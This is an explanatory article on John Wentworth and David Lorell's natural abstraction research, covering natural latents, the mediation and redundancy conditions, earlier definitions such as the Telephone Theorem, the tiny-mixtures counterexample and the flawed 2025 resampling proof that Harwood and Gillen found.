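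When no good natural latent exists, Alice can't guarantee translation this way, but the converse depends on Bobs whose latents copy their observables. For example, the type of the coin that Alice draws from her bag and flips twice is not redundant, so she has no guarantee of translation with a Bob who uses the first flip as his latent. But if Bob also thinks in terms of the coin's type, he can tell her which type it is, and the translation is perfect. A latent that fails the redundancy condition may therefore be perfectly translatable between the agents who actually exist. The theorem shows only that Alice can't be sure of this without knowing something about how Bob thinks. It doesn't show whether real minds resemble the Bobs in the theorem.

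### Errors in the diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove Mediator Determines Redund with diagrams instead of entropies. They start from X1 ← Λ → X2, whose error is the mediation error. Since X1 nearly determines Λ', they can attach a copy of Λ' to X1, which adds at most H(Λ'|X1) to the error. They then attach another copy to X2, at a cost of at most H(Λ'|X2), and get the chain

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'.

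Dropping X1 and X2 from the chain cannot increase the error. It leaves the diagram Λ' ← Λ → Λ', in which Λ determines Λ'. The total error is the same as in the entropy proof.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* sets out a more general method. Its Frankenstein rule applies to a distribution that fits two diagrams over the same variables, provided that some ordering of the variables agrees with all the arrows in both. One can then build a third diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either original. A diagram's error is a sum of non-negative terms, one per variable, and each of the new diagram's terms comes from one of the originals, so its error is at most the sum of the two original errors. Counting only the terms used gives a tighter bound.

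This method is why the bounds under weak redundancy grow with the number of observables. The proof builds one diagram for each observable left out and takes the arrows into each observable from that observable's own diagram, so the bound includes every redundancy error.

No proof can avoid this growth in general. Suppose a thousand independent sensors each have a 1% chance of having failed, and let Λ' be the complete record of failures. Any 999 sensors leave only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the record. A constant mediates exactly between the sensors because they are independent, but it leaves all 81 bits of the record undetermined.

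Under strong redundancy the growth disappears, because two observables are enough. If Alice's latent can be read off many observables, she can apply the theorem to whichever pair gives the smallest total error and ignore the rest. When a reader asked whether one observable might be enough, Wentworth and Lorell replied that the proof needs two, because it has to attach a copy of Λ' on each side of Λ.

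## Which definitions of natural abstraction came before, and why were they dropped?

Wentworth and Lorell published the mediation and redundancy conditions in December 2023. Wentworth had already spent about four years on earlier definitions of abstraction, but most of his theorems about them either concerned an infinite limit or had only proof sketches. In March 2023, Leon Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner reviewed that work in *Natural Abstractions*, wrote out formal proofs of two theorems, and listed the gaps in the rest.

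### Information relevant at a distance

Someone who types "4+3" into a computer and wants to know what will appear on the screen can ignore the exact voltages in the processor. A few microns away, nothing depends on them except through the numbers they encode. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth generalised from such cases. Each variable Xi has some neighbours, and an abstraction of Xi is a summary f(Xi) that predicts everything outside the neighbourhood, written Xfar, as well as Xi itself does:

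P(Xfar|Xi) = P(Xfar|f(Xi)).

He also gave a causal version for planning, in which the summary must keep working when someone intervenes on the distant variables. For example, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the second half of the trip knowing only which highway they will take and roughly when they will reach it.

Xi passes this test as a summary of itself, so the definition is only useful with the smallest f that works. Even that f isn't guaranteed to be small. In slides for a talk also called *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth presents it as an empirical finding that such summaries are low-dimensional.

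The definition also ties each abstraction to one part of the world. For the two flips of the coin from Alice's bag, the smallest summary of the first flip that predicts the second is the first flip itself, not the type of coin.

It also lacked a measure of how badly a summary fails. One reader asked about row hammer, a fault in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in the next row, so electrical details that programmers normally ignore matter.

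The summaries were also hard to compute. Computing them directly for a piece of wood requires the joint distribution of all its small patches, and 100 patches with ten states each have 10^100 combinations. Wentworth first tried linear approximations, which failed.

### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021 Wentworth compared the spread of information through the world to the game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Each layer of air around a toaster gets information about the toaster's temperature from the layer inside it, with some noise added. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2 and so on the layers, each of which depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The information that layer n carries about the original, I(M0;Mn), never rises from one layer to the next and can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit.

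Suppose that it has stopped falling, so that layers n and n+1 carry exactly the same information about M0. Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, works with variables that have finitely many values and shows that this happens exactly when

P(M0|mn) = P(M0|mn+1)

for every pair of values mn and mn+1 that can occur together. Either layer then gives the same distribution over the original message. Wentworth called a quantity that two layers share in this way a deterministic constraint. The block label in the first table is another example, since either observable determines it.

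According to the Telephone Theorem, only such constraints carry information in the limit. For example, in a sealed box of gas, each layer could be a snapshot of all the molecules a moment after the last. Energy, volume and the number of molecules stay fixed, while chaotic motion eventually destroys all other information about the starting state. Wentworth was excited about the theorem mainly because finding a constraint means solving equations, which is far easier than adding up probabilities over a huge number of states.

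*Uncharitable Summary*, a reader's comment on the theorem, calls the mathematics rather tautological, which is fair. The summary in the theorem is the distribution of M0 given the layer, so by definition it contains all the layer's information about M0. The rest of the argument is that a quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must level off.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary either. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is the whole message. Yet Wentworth sometimes cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, as the reviewers noted in their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*.

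They also warned readers about the word "deterministic", because the constraint may fail at every finite layer. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, each with an independent random error of about 1 mm, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each new piece, and so on. No two generations have exactly the same average length. But the errors in later generations increasingly cancel, so the average converges, and even after infinitely many generations it is within about 1 mm of the original length.

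### The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

Wentworth also wanted a compact way to write abstractions down. The classical Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem concerns independent samples from one distribution with unknown parameters Θ. Suppose that a summary of fixed size captures everything the samples reveal about Θ, however many samples there are. Then the distribution has the exponential-family form

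P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)) Π h(Xi),

where f and g return short lists of numbers, h is a positive function and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²), so the two sums determine the sample's mean and variance.

Wentworth's 2021 generalisation drops the requirement that the samples be independent and identically distributed. The variables can follow any Bayes net, but a few may then break the exponential form. If the summary has D numbers, and each variable needs at most k others to separate it from the rest of the net, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit of a million simple logic gates, k is 6, so a ten-number summary allows fewer than 360 exceptions. The bound is useless if one variable interacts directly with most of the others.

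Lang, Chan and Jenner formalised the proof, leaving only some regularity conditions to clarify. These conditions are needed because a sufficiently irregular one-to-one function can encode any list of real numbers as a single number, so limiting a summary to ten numbers would not limit how much information it holds.

Wentworth hoped to connect the theorem to abstraction by showing that a system still follows a sparse Bayes net once its abstraction is known. The theorem would then have replaced an enormous table of probabilities with a few functions. His proof was wrong, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that what he had tried to prove was false.

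### Redundancy as what survives resampling

In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth started instead from the intuition that an observer can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal and use it to predict the motion of any other patch. He tried to capture this with a resampling process that repeatedly picks a variable at random and replaces its value with a new draw from its distribution given all the others. The redundant information is the mutual information between the starting values and the values after many such steps.

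For a table with finitely many cells, the only information that survives endless redraws is the block label, and if every cell has nonzero probability, no information survives. To get a more useful result, Wentworth had to let the number of variables go to infinity along with the number of redraws, and what survives then depends on which grows faster.

Suppose 10,000 instruments measure a stick, each with an error of about 1 mm. Each round redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length, and shifts the average reading by about 0.014 mm. The average drifts by about 0.14 mm after 100 rounds and about 14 mm after a million. With infinitely many instruments it would never drift. Wentworth knew of this problem but wrote that he would ignore it and hope a mathematician would clean it up.

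Wentworth sketched proofs of two theorems. The first was that if variables interact only with their neighbours on some graph, they still do so once the redundant information is known. The second was that variables far apart on the graph are independent given that information. This would have improved on the Telephone Theorem, whose summary depends on how one draws the layers, because one summary would have worked for every choice of layers. He concluded that the abstractability claim, that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries at a distance, was "basically proven".

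Wentworth later told the reviewers that his proof sketch for the first theorem was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The second theorem's proof relies on the first, and neither theorem concerns the size of the summary. The definition also counts too much as redundant. If a system contains every variable exactly twice, all its information survives resampling, because each variable can be restored from its copy, but not every detail of the system is an abstraction.

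In December 2022 Wentworth proposed another definition, the minimal latent, which came closest to the one he eventually adopted. The variables are all independent given a minimal latent, and it contains only information that every other latent with this property also contains. The set of all variables except Xi has this property too, since only Xi is left to vary. The minimal latent's information must therefore be available without Xi, for every i, so it is preserved when any single variable is resampled. Lang, Chan and Jenner described this argument as informal and wanted a proof that minimal latents exist in realistic settings.

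### The 2023 review and Wentworth's answers

The reviewers had deeper objections than the missing proofs. The theorems about long chains described what happens at infinite distance, but useful abstractions exist at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to the gearbox but not to someone in another galaxy. Similarly, the current position of the molecule in the two-room building carries 0.919 bits about which room it was in a minute ago, 0.56 bits about ten minutes ago and 0.065 bits about an hour ago. This information approaches zero as the interval grows, so the Telephone Theorem would not count the room as an abstraction.

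Wentworth replied point by point in a comment titled *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, after the review's first objection. He agreed completely with the review about finite distances. He said he had kept his proofs informal because he expected approximation to be the right setting but did not yet know how to handle it, so formal proofs about limits would have been premature. One of the reviewers answered that most of the work would lie in turning the ideas into real statements about finite systems, and Wentworth conceded that this had been harder than he expected.

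He also accepted the objection about encoding, that information theory treats a scrambled message as equal to the original even if nobody could unscramble it in practice. He withdrew the phrase "basically proven" because his intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional, which he now thought was arguably not true in general.

The earlier definitions differed in their choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always either both at +1 or both at −1. Either position reveals the shared sign, so the sign is redundant. A physicist might instead describe the particles by their average position and their separation. The separation is always zero, so only the average reveals the sign and nothing is redundant.

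Wentworth argued that physics favours some descriptions, because interactions are local and an agent's senses do not mix the states of distant places. The result does not depend on how one describes the inside of each local patch. The reviewer was not convinced, since describing many particles by their centre of mass is ordinary physics. A long series of overlapping local changes can also add up to a global one.

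The reviewers found no theorem that learning systems would come to use these abstractions, and nothing to show that the abstractions form separate concepts. The speed and temperature of a gear are both redundant across its patches, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the mathematics defined only the total redundant information. Wentworth basically agreed with this criticism too. The reviewers also complained about the lack of experiments.

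### From the Lightcone Theorem to natural latents

Two months after the review, Wentworth published a result that doesn't need an infinite limit. The Lightcone Theorem starts with variables on a graph, in a random state drawn from their joint distribution. Each step redraws some of the variables, no two of them adjacent, conditional on their neighbours. After T steps, two groups of variables at least 2T links apart are exactly independent given the starting state. This is because each step can spread the effect of a random draw by only one link, so the two groups have no random draws in common.

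But the latent here is the whole starting state, which is as large as the system. With T = 0, it is a copy of the system. Wentworth proposed keeping only the part of the starting state relevant to the final one, which he hoped would be much smaller. He had no theorem about the size of this part or how to approximate it. In the later terminology, he had a mediator but not a redund.

The December 2023 definition of natural latents has both conditions, mediation and weak redundancy. Mediation comes from the 2020 idea that distant things are independent given a good summary. Weak redundancy keeps the resampling idea but uses only one redraw. A latent that satisfies it exactly keeps the same distribution when any single observable is redrawn. Wentworth also stopped treating an abstraction as a function of the low-level state. He had told the reviewers that it was probably a latent variable that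 can only be estimated from the state, as temperature is estimated from the average energy of one chunk of gas.

The new conditions don't use an infinite limit, so the question of which limit to take first no longer arises. They also need no graph and no definition of "far away". Every condition has an error measured in bits, and the proofs carry those errors through to the conclusion. The minimal latent argument became a theorem that a latent containing only what every mediator contains must satisfy both natural latent conditions. The Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem remain valid, but none of these proofs uses them, and the theory no longer depends on them.

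Wentworth and Lorell revived the exponential form as a conjecture. The obvious proof uses the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to have positive probability. That condition fails when dependent observables have an exact natural latent.

Other faults remained:

- The choice of variables still matters. In the example of the two particles, the sign is an exact natural latent over the two positions. Over the average and the separation, which are independent, a constant is enough. The translatability theorem of Wentworth and Lorell avoids the problem only by assuming an agreed split.
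- Nothing keeps a natural latent small. If two observables are copies of a million-bit file, the natural latent is the file.
- A natural latent over the patches of a gear contains both speed and temperature, and the conditions do not separate them into two concepts.
- The conditions still count bits and ignore how hard it is to extract them.

### Can one compute a natural latent from the observables?

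The December 2023 definition let someone check a proposed latent but gave no way to find one. Wentworth and Lorell proposed constructing one by resampling every observable once, simultaneously, each from its distribution given the original values of the others. Their universal natural latent conjecture was that if any approximate natural latent exists, then the resampled set, X′, is one too, though perhaps with larger errors.

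The idea is that each observable contains the natural latent plus some private noise. Redrawing one observable given the others replaces its noise but preserves the latent, which the others also contain. For example, with three batches of 500 die rolls, one would estimate the die's bias from two batches, draw a value for it, and generate 500 new rolls to replace the third, then do the same for the other two.

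In June 2024 they proved a version of this for at least three observables, after replacing weak redundancy with strong redundancy. The first step is to show that X′ needs only a redundancy test. Let R be all the observables except Xj. The chain rule gives

I(R;Xj|X′) = I(R;Xj) + I(R;X′|Xj) − I(R;X′).

The new value X′j has the same joint distribution with R as Xj does, so I(R;Xj) = I(R;X′j), which is at most I(R;X′). It follows that

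I(R;Xj|X′) ≤ I(R;X′|Xj).

The left side is a mediation error of X′, the dependence between Xj and the other observables that X′ does not explain. The right side is a redundancy error, the information the other observables give about X′ beyond what Xj gives. If the redundancy errors are small, the mediation errors must be small too.

The second step bounds the redundancy error of X′. If some latent has a mediation error of εmed and redundancy errors of εred, the redundancy error of X′ is at most 9εmed + 7εred. So if X′ has a large redundancy error, no latent can have both a small mediation error and small redundancy errors.

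Wentworth and Lorell checked this on the system of 24 noisy instruments. X′ had a mediation error of only 0.001 bits but a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits, and the hidden quantity had a strong redundancy error of 2.139 bits. Any natural latent for that system must therefore satisfy 9εmed + 7εred ≥ 2.13, so its two errors can't both be below 0.13 bits.

The proof does not cover the simplest case, two observables, although Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to hold there. The result does hold for the leaky table, where X′ has a mediation error of about 0.008 bits and redundancy errors of about 0.060 bits each, while the block of X1 has a mediation error of 0 and redundancy errors of 0 and 0.081 bits. The proof also leaves open the original conjecture, which assumed only weak redundancy. By September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell had moved to deterministic latents, which raised the separate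 question of whether a noisy natural latent guarantees a noise-free one.

### How many people have worked on this?

The programme has always been small. The entry *Natural abstractions* in an online directory of AI safety research estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, and names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, who developed condensation. The post index *Natural Abstraction* lists other contributors, including Thane Ruthenis, and critics such as Steven Byrnes and Charlie Steiner, but most of the formal definitions before 2023 were Wentworth's alone. Lang, Chan and Jenner were the first to write out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem, about a year and a half after it was made public.

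One of the three reviewers later wrote that people discussed natural abstractions much less than in 2023. The reviewer guessed this was partly because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and partly because other research directions had become popular.

The directory entry lists no budget. Lang worked on the review as a MATS scholar, and Alfred Harwood's critique *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) came out of a fellowship funded by the Long-Term Future Fund. In May 2023 Wentworth offered a $500 prize for solving one of the programme's mathematical problems.

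## What happens if two agents' predictions agree only roughly?

The translatability theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, which no two real agents do. Even in the story from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob find only that their odds are "roughly the same". Wentworth and Lorell would have liked to prove that if two agents' distributions differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε, their natural latents contain the same information to within some multiple of ε. But in June 2024 Wentworth published a counterexample, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

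### The million-bit channel

Let X1 be a random message of a million bits, and let X2 be the output of a channel that carries it. Under a distribution P0, the channel works, so X2 = X1 and the message is an exact natural latent. Under another distribution Q0, the channel is broken and X2 is a random string independent of X1, so a constant is an exact natural latent.

Alice is almost certain that the channel works and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each leaves a probability of 2^-50, about one in a quadrillion, for the other possibility:

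P = (1 − 2^-50) P0 + 2^-50 Q0 (Alice)

Q = 2^-50 P0 + (1 − 2^-50) Q0 (Bob)

Alice is nearly certain that the two strings will be identical, and she gives each identical pair a probability of almost exactly 2^-1,000,000. Bob gives it 2^-50 times as much, plus a negligible 2^-2,000,000 or so from his broken-channel component. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is about 50, so D(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. Bob expects two different strings. He gives each such pair a probability of about 2^-2,000,000, and Alice gives it 2^-50 times that, so D(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits.

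Wentworth then checks how natural each agent's latent is in that agent's own model. Bob uses a constant, which is perfectly redundant. Its mediation error is the mutual information between the strings. In Bob's model, the channel works with probability 2^-50, and its output then reveals a million bits, so the error is about 2^-50 × 1,000,000 ≈ 9 × 10^-10 bits. Alice uses a copy of X1, which mediates exactly. X2 leaves her latent uncertain only if the channel is broken, and the resulting redundancy error is also about 9 × 10^-10 bits. Both latents are therefore natural to within a billionth of a bit, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

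Suppose the message has N bits and the mixture weight is 2^-k. Then the divergences are about k bits, the errors are about N/2^k, and the latents differ by N bits. If N = 2^(k/2), the errors shrink towards zero as k grows, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence. No bound on the gap can therefore be proportional to the divergence or to any fixed power of it.

This doesn't contradict Mediator Determines Redund, which concerns a single distribution. Bob's constant is a mediator under his own probabilities, but under Alice's it leaves nearly a million bits of dependence unexplained, so it isn't a mediator in her model. The divergence is only 50 bits because it measures how surprised Bob would be to find the channel working, regardless of how much the two strings would then have in common.

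### Does a smaller divergence help?

Wentworth conceded that P and Q seem intuitively very different, and that one might blame the measure used to compare them. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is a large disagreement about whether a channel works, and a single bet would expose it.

The trouble persists even when the agents' predictions are much closer. Suppose Alice now gives the working channel a probability of only 1%, while Bob still gives it 2^-50. D(P‖Q) falls to 0.42 bits and D(Q‖P) to 0.014. Alice can use a latent that equals the message if the two strings match and is blank if they don't. Given either string, she has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the latent, because she is unsure only whether the channel worked. Mediation holds almost exactly. The latent has an entropy of about 10,000 bits, 1% of the message's million bits. Bob's constant latent is still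 natural for him to within a billionth of a bit.

A different measure of the agents' agreement wouldn't fix this. One candidate is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the information that a single draw gives about which of two distributions it came from. Lorell adopted it for the errors of latents in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), in response to a different failure. Its maximum is one bit, and it is almost exactly that for the original P and Q, so it correctly shows that they are far apart. For the 1% version it is only 0.005 bits, although the latents differ by 10,000 bits. Any measure that treats 1% and nearly 0% as close will have the same problem, because a rare event can carry any amount of information.

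What does work is a limit on how far the agents differ about each outcome. Suppose that no outcome is more than c times as likely for Alice as for Bob, and that Bob's latent has a mediation error of μ bits in his own model. Then its mediation error in Alice's model is at most

D(P‖Q) + c (μ + 0.85 √μ).

The first term is the agents' disagreement about the observables. The second is Bob's mediation error as Alice would weight it, with an allowance for outcomes that his factorised model makes too likely. Alice can then apply Mediator Determines Redund in her model. In the original example c is 2^50, so the bound is useless.

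The condition is also hard to meet for large observables, because c applies to the whole outcome. Two agents whose probabilities differ by 1% on each of 1,000 rolls can assign the whole sequence probabilities that differ by a factor of about 21,000.

### Latents that survive a change of weights

The match latent also works in the original example, where Alice trusts the channel and Bob doesn't. It is natural in both models, with redundancy errors of about 5 × 10^-14 bits, some 20,000 times smaller than those of the copy and the constant. A reader of Wentworth's post suggested that realistic agents would behave this way. An agent with two incompatible hypotheses about a system would keep a separate set of concepts for each, and a probability for which set applies. But the definition of a natural latent doesn't require Alice or Bob to do so, since the copy and the constant have errors of only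 about a billionth of a bit, which would pass almost any test.

In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024), Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem that suggests a stricter test. They wanted to know what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. Suppose several distributions P1, P2, … over the same observables are mixed with weights α1, α2, …, and a latent is defined by a fixed rule P(Λ|X). If this latent is natural over the mixture to within ε for every choice of weights, then it is natural to within ε over each component. The proof takes one step, because the weights can all be put on a single component. Wentworth and Lorell call this the trivial version.

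A reader offered an illustration that the post's writers endorsed. A trading firm averages several models' forecasts of the stock market. In the averaged forecast, some market factor accounts for the dependence between share prices, and either half of the shares is enough to estimate that factor. If this remains true however the firm weights its models, then every model must take the factor into account. The condition would fail if one of the models picked each price at random.

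The test separates the latents in the channel example. As the weight on the working channel goes from 0 to 1, the constant's mediation error rises from zero to a million bits, while the redundancy error of the copy of X1 falls from a million bits to zero. The match latent's error never exceeds one bit. If Alice's and Bob's distributions are mixtures of the same components, any latent of Bob's that is natural at every weight also mediates in Alice's model, so her own natural latent is nearly a function of it. The test needs a list of components, however, and an agent may hold a hypothesis that isn't on it.

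Wentworth and Lorell also gave a version that assumes only that the latent is natural at the actual weights and that its error doesn't change, to first order, when the weights shift slightly. The result holds for redundancy, even without the second assumption. The proof splits the mixture's redundancy error into a weighted average over the components. Within each component, the best guess at Λ from one observable is at least as good as the guess made for the mixture. A component with weight αj therefore has a redundancy error of at most ε/αj. This bound is very weak when the weight is 2^-50. Alice's copy of X1 has an error of 9 × 10^-10 bits, so the bound is a million bits, which is the copy's actual error when the channel is broken.

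For mediation the weaker version is false. Let X1 be a fair bit, and mix two distributions half and half, one in which X2 equals X1 and one in which X2 is its opposite. In the mixture the bits are independent, so a constant has no mediation error, and small changes in the weights leave the error at zero to first order. But in each component the constant has a mediation error of one bit. The published proof averages the log-probabilities of one component over outcomes drawn from another, and then mistakenly treats the two components as the same one. So only the trivial version gives a guarantee for both conditions.

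### Agreeing on what a value means

Wentworth added a separate repair to the counterexample post in July 2024. Each agent's latent is X′, the resampled observables from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, which each agent redraws using its own probabilities. Wentworth showed that the two agents then roughly agree on what a given value of X′ implies about X. The proof needs only the chain rule. For n observables, the divergence between the agents' joint distributions over X and X′ is D(P‖Q) for X plus one term for each redrawn observable, and none of those terms exceeds D(P‖Q). The disagreement about X given X′ can't be larger than this total, so on average it is at most (n + 1) D(P‖Q).

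For the channel, the bound is about 150 bits, and the actual disagreement is up to about 100, depending on whose probabilities one averages over. If Alice reports that both redrawn strings equal some particular message, Bob agrees with her that the channel worked and that both original strings were that message, even though he had thought such a report almost impossible. The two latents still differ by a million bits in how much information each usually gives its own agent about X. Wentworth called the bound mediocre and expected that a better proof could remove most of the dependence on n.

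He also suggested basing the theory on one distribution, the environment's true one. Both agents would look for latents that, as far as they can tell, are natural over that distribution. In the channel example, one agent would then be wrong, and the practical question would be how quickly evidence corrects such mistakes.

### Shared data and rare events

Evidence that bears on the disagreement quickly brings the agents' predictions together. Suppose Alice and Bob watch the first 150 bits of the message arrive intact, which was certain if the channel works and had probability 2^-150 if it is broken. Bob's odds on a working channel go from 2^-50 to 2^100, and Alice's from 2^50 to 2^200. Their odds still differ by a factor of 2^100, because the evidence multiplied both by 2^150. But both agents are now practically certain that the channel works, both would use the message as their latent, and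 the divergence between their predictions is negligible. The counterexample is therefore not much of a worry for agents who have seen a lot of the same data about things that happen often.

However, data provide little evidence about events that have not yet occurred. Suppose that the channel is usually broken but has some unknown chance of working on each use, and that it has failed on all 10,000 uses that both agents have seen. Alice, who initially considered every chance equally likely, now gives it about one chance in 10,000 of working next time. Bob thinks the chance is closer to 2^-50. D(P‖Q) is less than 0.004 bits, but Alice's match latent holds about 100 bits on average, while Bob's constant holds none. It would take about a million failures to bring Alice's average down to one bit.

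This average makes the disagreement look worse than it is in ordinary use. Alice expects her latent to be blank on 9,999 uses out of 10,000, and on those uses Bob misses nothing. The difference matters only when the channel works, and then Bob lacks a million-bit variable. Several readers thought a sudden change of this kind was right. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can reorganise how neuroscientists think about the brain, so 50 bits of evidence probably should replace an agent's concepts. But Alice wanted a guarantee in advance, and a translation that she and Bob agree on today may fail after the kind of surprise for which she would most want it.

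Another reader hopefully concluded from the 2025 version of the theorem that wherever a superintelligent machine predicts only slightly better than people do, its concepts should map onto theirs. Wentworth agreed that this would follow if the theorem tolerated approximate agreement, but said that it doesn't always. Two agents could have close predictive scores on average and still disagree about rare cases. Still, as a commenter on the 2024 counterexample fairly objected, agents trained on somewhat different data may not differ in the way P and Q do, since both agents in the counterexample hold extreme opinions about a single hypothesis with far-reaching consequences.

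Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a version of the result for agents who have seen exactly the same data, without assuming that their predictions match. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised learner that favours the shortest computer programs that reproduce its data. The observables are particular bit strings that both agents have seen, a latent is a string Λ, and description length replaces probability. Λ mediates if Λ plus one extra string for each observable is close to the shortest description of all the data together. It is redundant if, for each observable, Λ plus an extra string is close to the shortest description of that observable alone. If each agent finds a string that meets both conditions, a short program computes either string from the other.

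Tiny mixtures cause no trouble here, because neither agent is uncertain about the data. If the two strings they see match, both agents' latents amount to the message, and if the strings are unrelated, both latents are practically empty. The agents' prior beliefs about the channel make no difference. However, both agents must use the same programming language and background knowledge, and no computer can find the shortest description in general. The guarantee also covers only the strings they have seen, so Alice and Bob may still predict the next message differently.

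## Does a noisy natural latent guarantee a noise-free one?

The translatability theorem requires a deterministic natural latent, one that an observer can work out from either observable, but many good latents are only stochastic. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work suggested an example in which a bathroom mirror fogs up and the person in front of it gets goose pimples at about the same temperature. If you know the temperature, seeing the mirror tells you nothing more about the skin, and once you have seen the mirror, the skin tells you nothing more about the temperature. The temperature is a good stochastic natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because neither the mirror nor the skin shows whether the room is at 12°C or 14°C. An obvious noise-free substitute is whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

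Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a substitute always exists, and they had two reasons to want a proof. They recalled in September 2025 that they had kept the stochastic definition in their earlier paper, despite its messier guarantees, because they worried that the deterministic one was too special to apply to the real world. Stochastic latents are also easier to look for in data. A researcher can search a dataset for three measured variables, each of which nearly mediates between the other two, and treat one of them as a latent over the others.

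The conjecture concerns a latent Λ whose three stochastic errors, I(X1;X2|Λ), I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1), are all at most ε. It asserts that there is then another latent Γ with

I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ Cε, H(Γ|X1) ≤ Cε and H(Γ|X2) ≤ Cε,

where C is a fixed number that works for every distribution. When ε is zero this is true, because the block label serves as Γ. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the approximate case. They would have been happy with a C of 2 or 3, and the bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

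### The proof of August 2025

Nobody claimed the bounty, and four months later Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, with C = 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

They began by resampling the latent, replacing Λ with a fresh draw Λ′ from its distribution given X2 alone. Once X2 is known, X1 gives no information about such a draw, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) is exactly zero. The other two errors also had to stay small. For the remaining redundancy error, they relied on a theorem from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. According to that theorem, if both redundancy errors of a latent are at most ε, then the one that resampling doesn't remove is at most 9ε afterwards. The bound on the mediation error followed by symmetry, because each of the three stochastic conditions requires one of the variables Λ, X1 and X2 to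 mediate between the other two, and redrawing Λ from X2 gives the same joint distribution as redrawing X1 from X2.

Next they considered all latents at least as good as Λ′ on every error, and picked one for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. By setting derivatives to zero, they showed that if two values of this latent can both occur with the same value of X2, those values imply exactly the same probabilities for X1.

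The last step was to merge those values, which added no error because they already made the same predictions about X1. After the merge, each value of X2 goes with only one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of X2. The error I(Λ;X2|X1) therefore equals H(Λ|X1), because X2 removes all the uncertainty about the latent that X1 leaves. The result is a deterministic natural latent with errors of at most 9ε, 0 and 9ε.

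### What went wrong

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves, but when the proof appeared they worked through it instead, hoping to lower the constant. In October 2025, after about 20 hours of work, they found that the resampling theorem was false.

The theorem's proof needed to add up distances between distributions, which Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't allow because it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. To work around this, Wentworth and Lorell kept the latent with a small probability z and otherwise replaced it with a blank. This shrinks every error by the same factor z, so a bound on the ratio of errors that holds for tiny errors would hold for all errors. They argued that for tiny errors, the divergence is about twice the squared Euclidean distance between the lists of square roots of the probabilities, and Euclidean distance does obey the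 triangle inequality. They needed to add three such distances, each at most about √ε, which gives a total of at most about 3√ε, or 9ε after squaring.

But the approximation is accurate only if the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome. Multiplying both probabilities by z shrinks the difference between them but doesn't change their ratio. If one distribution gives a value of the latent a million times the probability that the other does, the true divergence is about 6.4 times the approximation, however small z is, and the discrepancy grows with the ratio.

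An example with two warehouse alarms shows how resampling exploits this. Once in a million nights, both alarms go off. Once in a hundred million nights, alarm 2 goes off alone. On all other nights both are silent. A neighbour phones the owner only when both go off, and then with probability 1%. The latent is whether the neighbour phones. Someone who knows what alarm 1 did learns nothing more about the call by checking alarm 2, and someone who knows what alarm 2 did learns only about 1.4 × 10^-10 bits more on average by checking alarm 1.

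Now redraw the latent from alarm 2 alone. The redrawn call can happen on a night when only alarm 2 went off. On such a night, a person who knows that alarm 1 is silent thinks there is one chance in a hundred million that alarm 2 went off, so a call gives them nearly 27 bits of information about alarm 2. The average redundancy error is now about 2.6 × 10^-9 bits, or 18 times the original error, although the theorem allowed at most 9 times. If double alarms become a thousand times rarer, and lone alarms with them, the ratio rises to about 25, and it keeps growing without limit. (The theorem assumed that every combination of values is possible. Giving alarm 1 a tiny enough chance of going off alone hardly changes the numbers.)

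None of this refutes the conjecture. The neighbour's call explains almost none of the dependence between the alarms, so a constant latent does almost as well.

When Harwood and Gillen's program produced a counterexample, Gillen assumed there was a numerical bug and spent a full day looking for it before he reconsidered. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar counterexamples in their own tests and at first attributed them to numerical error.

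### What depended on the failed step

When Wentworth and Lorell had confirmed the problem, they put the probability that it was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at more than 80%. The chunk turned out to be smaller than that suggests, because the main theorems never used the resampling theorem:

- Mediator Determines Redund follows from the chain rule and needs no resampling. Wentworth and Lorell proved the original stochastic theorems in December 2023.
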